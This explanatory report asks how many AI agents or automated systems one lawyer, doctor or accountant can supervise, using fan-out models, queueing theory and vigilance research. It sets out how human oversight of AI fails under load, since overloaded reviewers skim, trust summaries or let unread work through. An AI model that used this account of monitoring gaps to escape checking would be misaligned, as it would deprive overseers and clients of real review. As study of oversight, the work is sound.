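# How many automated systems can one professional supervise? Oversight ratios in law, medicine and accounting

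## What it means to supervise automated professional work

Software now drafts contracts, reads medical scans, renews prescriptions and reconciles accounts, while a licensed lawyer, doctor or accountant remains answerable for the result. The *oversight ratio* is the number of such systems that one professional supervises. A *system* is one automated worker, such as an image-reading program or an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps). An *output* is one finished piece of its work that somebody could check, such as a scan reading, a renewal decision or a contract. Adding a system costs a firm little, but each professional's time is limited, so every firm that automates ends up setting an oversight ratio, whether deliberately or not.

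A partner in a law firm might sign for the work of three systems, one that writes research notes, one that reviews contracts and one that compiles chronologies from clients' documents. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, an Italian AI specialist, describes how signing a research note might go. A trainee brings the partner a note on limitation (the deadline for bringing a claim), drafted with an AI tool and citing six real authorities. The partner checks the citations, reads the conclusion, finds it convincing and signs without testing the reasoning. A junior's own draft usually shows where its writer was unsure, in a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, but the AI-assisted note reads as finished throughout. Patron's example involves only one system; with all three running, contracts and chronologies that look just as finished would pile up while the partner was still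 reading the note.

Some firms already work in roughly this way. Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* describes a law firm that Michael Pierson and Joel M. Ferdinand founded without the usual junior lawyers.

### Why a licensed person answers for the work

Clients of lawyers, doctors and accountants mostly cannot judge the work they are paying for. A patient cannot check how a scan was read, and a bank that lends based on audited accounts did not watch the auditor test them. Governments deal with this by reserving much of the work for people who have passed examinations, owe duties to the client and often to a court or the public, and can lose their licence. Anyone who relies on the work can see from the signature whom to hold responsible.

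Meyers and Adler (2026) write in *Who supervises the system?* that an AI agent has "no license to lose or judgment to train". Yet it can take in a legal matter, research it, draft the motion and choose its own next steps. The lawyer used to supervise an answer to a question and now supervises a series of delegated decisions. Regulators have so far not changed the lawyer's duty. Legal Futures reported that the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, warned in August 2026 that reliance on an AI output would be no defence.

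A professional's duty stays the same however many systems they supervise, but they have less attention to give each piece of work they sign. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, sees two dangers in this. The first is that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is checking it, and that trust is misplaced if the human checks badly. The second is what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure that the machine's design made likely, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a collision. A professional who signs for more work than anyone could read is especially exposed to this.

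### Forms of supervision

How many systems one professional can supervise depends first on what the supervision involves. In *review before release*, a professional approves each output before it takes effect. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the common name "human-in-the-loop" for this kind of active involvement, and gives the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial while a researcher confirms its selections. In *review after release*, the professional examines outputs that have already taken effect. This avoids waiting for approval, but it is suitable only when mistakes can be undone. If an agent asks about an irreversible action it has already taken, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts that as notification, not control.

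*Sampling* means checking a share of the outputs and letting the rest through. *Escalation* means passing a case to a professional when the system or a rule triggers it or a client asks for it. *Flagged outputs* are those that a risk score or rule selects for human checking. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials on its own and passes on those it cannot handle, for instance because it cannot tell whether the side effect was serious. They call this "human-on-the-loop" and recommend it for low-risk work.

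An example with invented numbers shows how much these methods differ. Suppose that a doctor has six hours a day to check prescription renewals, and that each system issues 40 decisions a day, one of them wrong. The doctor takes three minutes to check a decision and recognises four out of five of the wrong decisions checked, a *catch rate* of 80%. A *released error* is a wrong decision that reaches a patient because nobody checked it or because the check missed it. For escalation, suppose that each system passes two cases a day to the doctor, that these are harder and take 15 minutes each, and that they include half of all the wrong decisions.

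| Form of supervision | Checking time per system per day | Systems one doctor can cover | Decisions per day | Released errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every decision before release | 120 minutes | 3 | 120 | 0.6 |
| Review of every decision after release | 120 minutes | 3 | 120 | 3, of which the doctor later finds 2.4 |
| Sampling of one decision in ten, before release | 12 minutes | 30 | 1,200 | 27.6 |
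| Escalation of two decisions in 40, before release | 30 minutes | 12 | 480 | 7.2 |

The same doctor, working the same six hours, can cover from three to thirty systems, depending on how the output is reviewed. Sampling multiplies the ratio by ten and the daily number of released errors by 46, partly because there are more decisions and partly because nobody sees most of them. Moving the full review to after release doesn't change the ratio, since reading takes just as long. Every row also assumes a *utilisation* of 100%, meaning that checking fills all the time the doctor has for it, so one slow case would delay the rest.

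Escalation is the easiest method to misjudge, because an agent that handles 95% of cases without help does not remove 95% of the labour. In the example, the doctor sees only 5% of the decisions but spends a quarter of the time that a full review would take, because the escalated cases are the hard ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) expresses this as an accounting identity in which the share of cases that people keep generally differs from the share of work they keep. Besides the work on escalated cases, a firm must count any remaining review of ordinary cases, the rework that the system's mistakes create, and any random audits.

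A firm can mix these methods. Patron advises law firms to sort tasks by the consequences of an error, and warns that supervision that tries to re-examine everything "will collapse under its own weight". A supervisor can read a covering letter or a standard clause as if a junior had drafted it and compare it with the file. A research note that decides whether the client brings a claim needs closer supervision, because the software has shaped the legal reasoning itself.

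### What professional firms do now

Researchers at King's College London asked senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms, from global names to boutiques, how they use generative AI. Solon and McBurney summarise the answers in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, and the practice they describe is close to review before release. Many interviewees described a 20-60-20 rule, in which people do the first 20% of a task, software does the next 60%, and people do the last 20%. People start by framing the problem, which includes writing and ordering the prompts, and finish by judging the output. The firms keep people in both roles because the models still hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) and lack context about the client's affairs, and because the firms doubt that clients would keep paying high fees for advice that came mostly from a machine.

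If the percentages are shares of working time, a professional who still does 40% of every task can take on at most two and a half times as many tasks as before, no matter how many systems handle the middle 60%. That is far below a ratio of thirty systems to one doctor. But the figures are a rule of thumb from senior people describing their own firms. The interviews include no count of systems per person and no data on how many errors the last fifth of the work catches.

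Senior partners are using AI for tasks that junior staff used to do, and the firms report flatter structures and fewer ways into the profession. Some respondents worried about how this will affect the supply of experienced people. *Deskilling*, strictly, means losing a skill because a system now does the task. These juniors may never acquire the skill, and the firms will need them as reviewers in twenty years.

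### Why "systems per person" is a poor unit

An oversight ratio, the number of systems per professional, does not measure how much checking the professional has to do. A lawyer who supervises ten systems that each write one memo a day can check all the memos in five hours, if each takes half an hour. A lawyer who supervises a single system that makes a thousand decisions a day would need more than 33 hours to check each day's decisions, even at two minutes each.

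In *Human-Agent Ratio*, a guide from the coding-tool company Augment Code, Shah (2026) makes a similar comparison between two software teams, again with made-up inputs. A team of eight engineers responsible for a revenue-earning product has 40 hours a week left for supervising agents. Each agent submits eight changes a week, which take an hour and a quarter each to review, and needs two hours of administration. That takes 12 hours per agent, so the team can sustain three agents. A maintenance team of six engineers has 100 hours left. Each of its agents submits 20 changes a week, but these are small and take a quarter of an hour each to review. Each agent takes seven hours, including administration, so the team can sustain fourteen, nearly five times as many as the larger team.

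A ratio therefore means little unless it is reported with each system's output, the time spent on each check and the share of errors caught. Of these, software has changed output the most. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from earlier work showing that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who is concentrating can read 20 to 40.

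The time a check takes depends on the length and kind of work being checked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length has grown rapidly, and a reviewer needs far longer to verify a day's work than a paragraph. Research on supervision has not kept up. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who delegated only fairly small tasks, which made checking afterwards easier. Some work is also quick to produce but slow to verify, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues that finds human oversight hardest to scale for such work.

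The catch rate is the easiest quantity for firms to leave out. Shah's formula has no term for it. If the product team's reviewers halved their time on each change by skimming, the formula would allow them five agents instead of three, even if they no longer caught any errors. The partner in Patron's example has a smaller version of the same problem, because a citation check is quick and finds invented cases well but cannot detect when the note applies a real case to the wrong facts. Reviewers also pay less attention when a system is usually right (*automation complacency*) and sometimes accept its wrong answer over contrary evidence or their own judgement (*automation bias*).

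A firm also cannot use public records to work out what share of AI errors its reviewers catch. According to Legal Futures, one tracker of confirmed or suspected AI hallucinations in UK court cases had 81 entries in autumn 2026, and a worldwide database had 2,149. Both contain only errors that somebody noticed, so they leave out advice that was plausible, properly cited and wrong.

### Microsoft's human-agent ratio and the search for a limit

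Microsoft, which sells AI agents to businesses, did much to popularize the idea of a standard ratio. Its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed a new metric for companies, the "human-agent ratio", and told leaders to decide how many agents each role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. According to Microsoft, having too few agents per person leaves both underused, while having too many overwhelms people's capacity for judgement, creates business risk and may burn out staff. Microsoft called the right balance "task-specific" and gave no number. The report drew on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries about their plans, attitudes and workloads, but it did not measure how well a person supervising five agents checks their work compared with a person supervising two.

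Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) counts 15 times as many active agents in the company's office software as a year earlier, and warns that the risk compounds when bad outputs get through at scale. It advises firms to decide who reviews the agents' performance and who may change their workflows, but still gives no ratio of agents to supervisors.

Nobody else has measured a general limit either. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 1 December 2026) still described the effective management of agents as "more art than science". In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), the business scholar Tom Davenport suggested a ceiling of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, but he gave this as an opinion, without data.

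The closest thing to a measurement of how many systems one person can supervise comes from programming, where people run several agents at once and turn to whichever one needs attention. *Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can keep running, and it depends on how long each agent works alone and how long it then needs attention. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, of whom eight usually ran three sessions at once and most ran between two and four. The researchers then built a dashboard for managing several agents and tested it on 16 developers. With it, participants finished short coding tasks faster and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting an agent. Fan-out therefore rose with no sign that participants checked the agents' work any better, which matters for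 professionals who are responsible for the output.

A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, reported by Fortune (2026), also found a threshold at three. Respondents felt more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more. It would be rash to infer a general limit from the two findings, because the survey counted tools that people use, not agents whose work they check, and relied on respondents' own sense of their productivity.

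Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, suggest how hard it can be for people to keep up with the agents they supervise. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the week. The 80% is the share of session time that agents spent waiting for a person's answer. *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) cautions that this measure counts someone who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. The reading time is more relevant to a profession, because a partner who signs a note has vouched for it, while a software company can decide that nobody needs to read most of what its agents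 write.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload rather than the number of systems, with a separate maximum for each level of risk and period of time. The firm tracks approvals per hour, the time spent on each one and the share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer finds. When the workload exceeds the limit, the firm has to slow the systems down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

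## How much work one reviewer can check

One way to estimate how many systems a person can supervise comes from robotics. An operator gives a search robot a destination, and the robot travels alone until it arrives, gets stuck or strays. It then achieves little until the operator returns to it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich defined neglect time as how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort as the work of setting it going again. From these they derived fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can supervise.

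### Deriving fan-out

Take a system that runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention. Its full cycle lasts 36 minutes, and the supervisor is busy with it for six of them, or one sixth of the time. Six such systems would fill the supervisor's time completely. In general:

fan-out = (time alone + time needing attention) ÷ time needing attention = (time alone ÷ time needing attention) + 1

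With these numbers, 30 ÷ 6 + 1 = 6 systems. The "plus one" is the system the supervisor is attending to while the other five run.

By this formula, a designer can raise fan-out from 6 to 11 either by doubling the time a robot works alone to an hour or by halving the attention it needs to three minutes. Olsen and Goodrich warned that these two times depend on each other. A robot that takes instructions in formal logic could work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take the operator more time than the extra independence saves. Olsen and Goodrich also noted that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Fan-out then rises while the robot gets less done, so fan-out, like any other count of systems per person, doesn't measure how much work gets done.

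The formula also gives only an upper limit. A supervisor could handle all six systems only if they needed help strictly in turn, and if the supervisor noticed each request immediately and took up the task without pausing to remember what that system was doing.

### What operators managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Participants raced for cash prizes, and each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers defined fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. Participants kept about 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle. They kept 5.1 moving when the robots could plan a path around obstacles, and 9.1 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. With a smaller display that required scrolling, the average for path-planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

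Olsen and Wood suggested that the attention a robot needs has four parts: looking over all the robots to choose the next one, regaining its context, deciding what it should do, and entering the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. Adding systems therefore also raises the time each one needs, which the simple formula treats as fixed.

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested how many simulated robots one person could direct. Twelve participants directed teams of two, four, six and eight robots through an unknown maze for eight minutes at a time. The robots had to carry objects out, and any robot still inside at the end counted as lost. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a video image. The number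 of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but the number of robots lost kept rising. Crandall and Cummings put the real fan-out, the number of robots one person can control effectively, at between four and six.

Their timings show what happened to each robot:

| Robots in the team | Attention per cycle | Running alone | Waiting for the operator | Share of the cycle spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
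| 2 | 18 seconds | 22 seconds | 9 seconds | 18% |
| 4 | 17 seconds | 37 seconds | 27 seconds | 33% |
| 6 | 16 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 43% |
| 8 | 16 seconds | 52 seconds | 68 seconds | 50% |

Participants gave each robot nearly the same attention per visit whatever the size of the team. The extra robots mostly added waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the time needing attention in the formula. If each system in the first example also waited four minutes for its supervisor, fan-out would fall from 6 to 30 ÷ (6 + 4) + 1 = 4. They also measured the waits of 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that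 anything was wrong. Including all the waits reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even these operators, who had to step in only for exceptions, lost about a third of their predicted capacity, mainly because they failed to notice problems. Another version of the software recommended changes to relieve busy periods ahead, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The waits were measured, but the capacities had to be calculated because everyone in the experiment supervised exactly four drones.

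Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate the time an operator needs to regain context, because their logs recorded when the operator clicked on a drone but not when the operator had understood its situation. A lawyer moving from a lease to a share purchase probably needs much longer than someone glancing at a map, and no robot experiment has measured how long.

Neither version of the formula predicts well. Applied to Crandall and Cummings' own timings, the original predicts between two and a little over four robots, and the version with waiting predicts fewer than two, but the real figure was four to six. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common models both predicted too many robots rather than too few. They attribute this to neglect time, which mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long its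 operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and the further the operator's estimate is from that ability, the further fan-out falls below the maximum. Olsen and Wood had already observed that their participants often stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot. A lawyer who doubts a drafting system will likewise check its work halfway through, even if the system could have continued alone.

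### Outputs, minutes and reviewing time

The robots in these experiments mostly stopped when nobody attended to them. A contract-review system goes on producing reviews, which either pile up or go out unread. For professional work, then, the more useful limit concerns the flow of outputs. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer's time per output at the required depth, and C is the reviewing time available. L has to cover everything the reviewer does with an output. That includes working out what kind of statement it makes, judging whether it is right, and acting on the result, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The multiplication itself is hardly in doubt; the uncertain part is whether an institution can say what depth it requires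 and how many minutes that takes.

A reviewer who has 360 minutes a day for checking and needs five minutes per check can check 360 ÷ 5 = 72 outputs a day. If each system produces 40 outputs a day, the reviewer can check every output from 72 ÷ 40 = 1.8 systems. The fan-out formula gives the same answer if each system pauses while its output is checked. Each system then spends nine minutes per output, four working alone and five under review, and 4 ÷ 5 + 1 = 1.8. Like Shah's formula for engineering teams, this calculation leaves out the catch rate.

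If the firm assigns more systems than that, something has to give:

| Systems | Outputs per day | Minutes needed | Share the reviewer can check in full | Minutes per output if the reviewer looks at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 200 | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 400 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 400 | 2,000 | 18% | 0.9 |

Naito argues that when load exceeds capacity, errors are less likely to be detected, because the reviewer either skips some outputs or checks all of them less thoroughly. A manager who looks only at the log of caught errors may not notice the change. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong and a full check catches 80% of those. With 1.8 systems, the reviewer checks all 72 outputs each day, catches about 2.9 errors and releases 0.7. With five systems, the reviewer checks 72 of the 200 outputs, picked at random, and still catches about 2.9 errors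 a day, but releases 7.1.

Naito cites research on patent examiners that provides some evidence of what happens when professional reviewers have less time to check each case. Examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, so one might have expected their decisions to improve.

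The rest of Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns growth. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, load eventually overtakes capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. At 30% growth a year, doubling an otherwise fixed staff of reviewers postpones that moment by only 2.6 years. This applies most directly to patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people send them. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because a hospital controls its caseload. A law or accounting firm that decides how many systems to run is more like the hospital, and it can keep V × L within C by switching a system off.

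### Why the reviewer needs slack

A ratio of 1.8 keeps the reviewer busy for all 360 minutes, which works only if outputs arrive exactly when the reviewer is free. In practice, several may arrive together, and then none for a while. The reviewer cannot use idle minutes to check outputs that have not arrived yet, so a queue forms even when there is enough time on average.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply a standard result of queueing theory to the human checking of AI output. For work that reaches one reviewer at random times:

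mean wait = [utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × mean checking time

The term c² measures how much checking times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simplest textbook queue, most checks are short, a few are long, and c² equals 1, so the middle factor is also 1 and drops out. If checks average five minutes, the mean wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 × 5 = 20 minutes at 80% utilisation and 0.95 ÷ 0.05 × 5 = 95 minutes at 95%.

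| Utilisation | Outputs checked per day | Systems per reviewer, at 40 outputs each | Mean wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 0.9 | 5 minutes |
| 70% | 50 | 1.3 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 58 | 1.4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 65 | 1.6 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 68 | 1.7 | 95 minutes |
| 100% | 72 | 1.8 | grows without limit |

Planning for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time cuts the ratio from 1.8 systems per reviewer to about 1.4, or seven systems for every five reviewers. Raising that to 95% adds about a quarter of a system per reviewer, but the average output waits nearly five times as long. At 95%, a reviewer has only 18 spare minutes a day to work off a backlog, so one difficult contract can delay everything behind it until the next day.

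The right workload depends on how much harm a delay would do, and queueing theory gives no special reason to choose 80%. A firm that reviews routine accounts at the end of the month can tolerate more waiting than a doctor who approves urgent prescriptions. Human performance is another reason to stay below 80%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a 70% limit would mean about 1.3 systems.

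The calculated waits depend on the assumptions. If every check took exactly five minutes, c² would be zero and the waits would halve. The formula also gives a long-run average, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue may not see the full 95 minutes. Waits can be longer when systems run overnight. If 58 outputs are ready when the reviewer arrives, the average one waits more than two hours even at 80% utilisation, because they all arrived at once.

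Errors that get past the reviewer can also create work later, which Bartolucci and Vivo count as part of the human time each task takes. In their simulated example, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand. With AI assistance, the person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and later needs a long repair. The average time per task still falls to 51 minutes. But AI-assisted tasks wait longer in the queue than manual ones unless doing the work by hand would keep staff busy more than 76% of the time. This is because a few long repairs hold up many short reviews, and the nine minutes saved per task outweigh that delay only when staff are busy enough. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 76% threshold is not a guide for real offices.

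### How much checking each output deserves

So far, each check has taken a fixed time. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask what a sensible reviewer would do who can judge roughly how risky each draft is, perhaps from vague citations or a missing calculation. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue. The reviewer should therefore examine a draft only if its probability of error exceeds a threshold:

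threshold = cost of reviewing time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from an escaped error)

As the queue gets longer, time spent on one draft delays more of the others, so the reviewer raises the threshold, the chance of error above which a draft gets read. More drafts go through unread, and those above the threshold get less time. In one simulated case, risky drafts become more common. The extra checking they need lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which the reviewer would have examined before, now goes through unread. The reviewer in this case is busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%.

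The reviewer in this model makes the best use of limited time and is neither tired nor complacent. Bartolucci and Vivo derived the result mathematically and did not test it on people. If it holds for real reviewers, telling them to be more careful would help little while the queue stays long.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how checking time should follow the system's error rate. He treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely than the last to turn up the error. The reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the time somebody will later lose to an error that escapes. The best checking time is then

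κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find an existing error, q is the share of drafts with an error, c is the time lost to an error that escapes review, and R is the time to repair one that the reviewer finds. If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, R is ten minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%.

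With these figures, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and about nine minutes if the error rate is 5%. Each halving of the error rate saves the same three and a half minutes until the threshold is near. Not counting time for repairs, a reviewer with 360 minutes a day could check 29 drafts from the first system and 41 from the second, which is only 40% more for half the error rate.

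In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile, the reviewer lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts however good the system is. A better system makes fewer errors, but the reviewer spends less time on each draft and misses a larger share of them. The second system's reviewer also handles more drafts, so errors reach clients about once every three days instead of once every four. A firm that raises its oversight ratio whenever its software improves should expect a similar result.

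Reviewers do worse when they trust a system too much than when they trust it too little. If a system is wrong in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the missed errors raise the total time lost by more than 33 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes. To justify ending review, a firm would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors, which would give it 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

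Lijo found that the exact logarithm no longer held when he assumed other search curves, though too much trust still never made the work slower or better. In his one experiment, an AI model checked draft business briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it switched abruptly from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything. When he understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. Human reviewers may respond differently.

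### What developers do when they supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews that Microsoft researchers conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews describe what supervisors do and where their time goes, but do not measure how many errors they catch.

Much of the time spent on supervision goes into work done before the agent produces any output. Developers write standing instructions, list actions the agent must never take, and draft a plan with it before it starts. They split large tasks into small ones that are easier to test. One reason they gave was that this preparation reduces later repairs. A formula that counts only minutes per check omits this time, although it comes out of the same working day. If the reviewer with 360 minutes spent an hour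 preparing the systems' tasks, full checking would cover 1.5 systems instead of 1.8.

Hardly any of the developers watched an agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that a confused agent rarely recovered when redirected, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers did most of their checking at the end, and found it slow because they had not written the code themselves.

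The developers also felt they had to review the whole output again after each correction, because an agent that fixes one mistake may change other parts of the code. If a third of outputs needed a second full check, the average checking time per output would rise from five minutes to 6.7, and the reviewer could cover 54 outputs a day, or 1.35 systems, before allowing any slack.

To keep up, the developers took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed a summary of the changes. When an agent used a programming library they did not know, some trusted it, although a reviewer applying a risk threshold would check unfamiliar code more closely. Several said they took shortcuts because there was so much code and they had to move fast. That fits Bartolucci and Vivo's account of congestion, although the interviews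 are not enough to rule out overconfidence.

Developers also checked more closely when a mistake would be more serious. One whose software other teams had to build on said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, who made prototypes for demonstrations, was content to let the agent "run wild".

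## Why reviewers miss errors in mostly correct work

Even a developer who reads every line will miss some errors. The calculations so far have assumed that a full check catches 80% of wrong outputs, regardless of the system or how long the reviewer has been working. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who look for occasional faults, and their experiments suggest that the catch rate tends to fall over a long watch, when errors are rare, when the reviewer has to divide attention between other tasks and a system that performs steadily, and when the reviewer can see the system's wrong answer.

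### Attention during a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth began in 1943 to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In his test, participants watched a clock-like dial and had to report the pointer's occasional double steps. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

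Mackworth found a reliable drop in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the drop, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling a signal from the background (lower *sensitivity*) or may want stronger evidence before reporting anything (a stricter *criterion*). Klein and Feltmate also take seriously the possibility that people stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Teaching reviewers what errors look like would help with the first problem but probably not the others.

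Mackworth's results apply best to supervisors who watch systems while the systems are running, because his signals disappeared within moments, whereas an error in a contract stays on the page. Most of the developers in the Microsoft interviews had stopped doing this. But even people with unlimited time miss errors, especially when errors are rare.

### Rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for weapons in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

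Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the practice's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 added cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

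The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the readers did better in the laboratory session, which lasted about three hours.

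Rarity seems to reduce people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional searchers were no less prone to this shift than novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which is a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

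Feedback after every answer made the shift larger, because people who keep hearing that "nothing here" was correct learn to expect nothing. Lawyers and accountants seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem in their work. But the radiologists in the clinic didn't get it either, and they still missed nearly a third of the cancers.

Attention may also wander more when there is little to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked mind-wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind-wandering. If they are right, some misses that look like the result of caution may be due to inattention.

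How often each kind of error occurs matters, as well as the total error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a smartphone game about airport security found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A contract-review system might make errors in 5% of its outputs, mostly omitting a standard clause but reversing who owes a payment in one output in a thousand. A reviewer used to looking for omissions may well miss the reversal, which is the worse mistake.

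### Systems that behave consistently

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. In a simulated cockpit, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some, the software's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable software. When watching for faults was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

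*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report, describes a closely matching experiment with 24 people. The researchers programmed 16 faults into every ten minutes, and the software caught either 14 or nine of them. People whose software alternated between the two levels soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose software never changed. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but did not catch up with the first.

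The researchers were surprised that, among people whose software stayed equally accurate throughout, it made no difference whether the software caught 87.5% of faults or 56.25%. This suggests that people relaxed because the system was predictable, and that higher accuracy alone did not make them watch less. But both levels are far below what a firm would accept from a drafting or bookkeeping system, so the experiment cannot show what happens between 95% and 99%.

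A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A partner who checks research notes between client calls is much like the participants with three tasks, while one who sets aside an hour just for checking is closer to those who only had to watch for faults.

### Wrong advice

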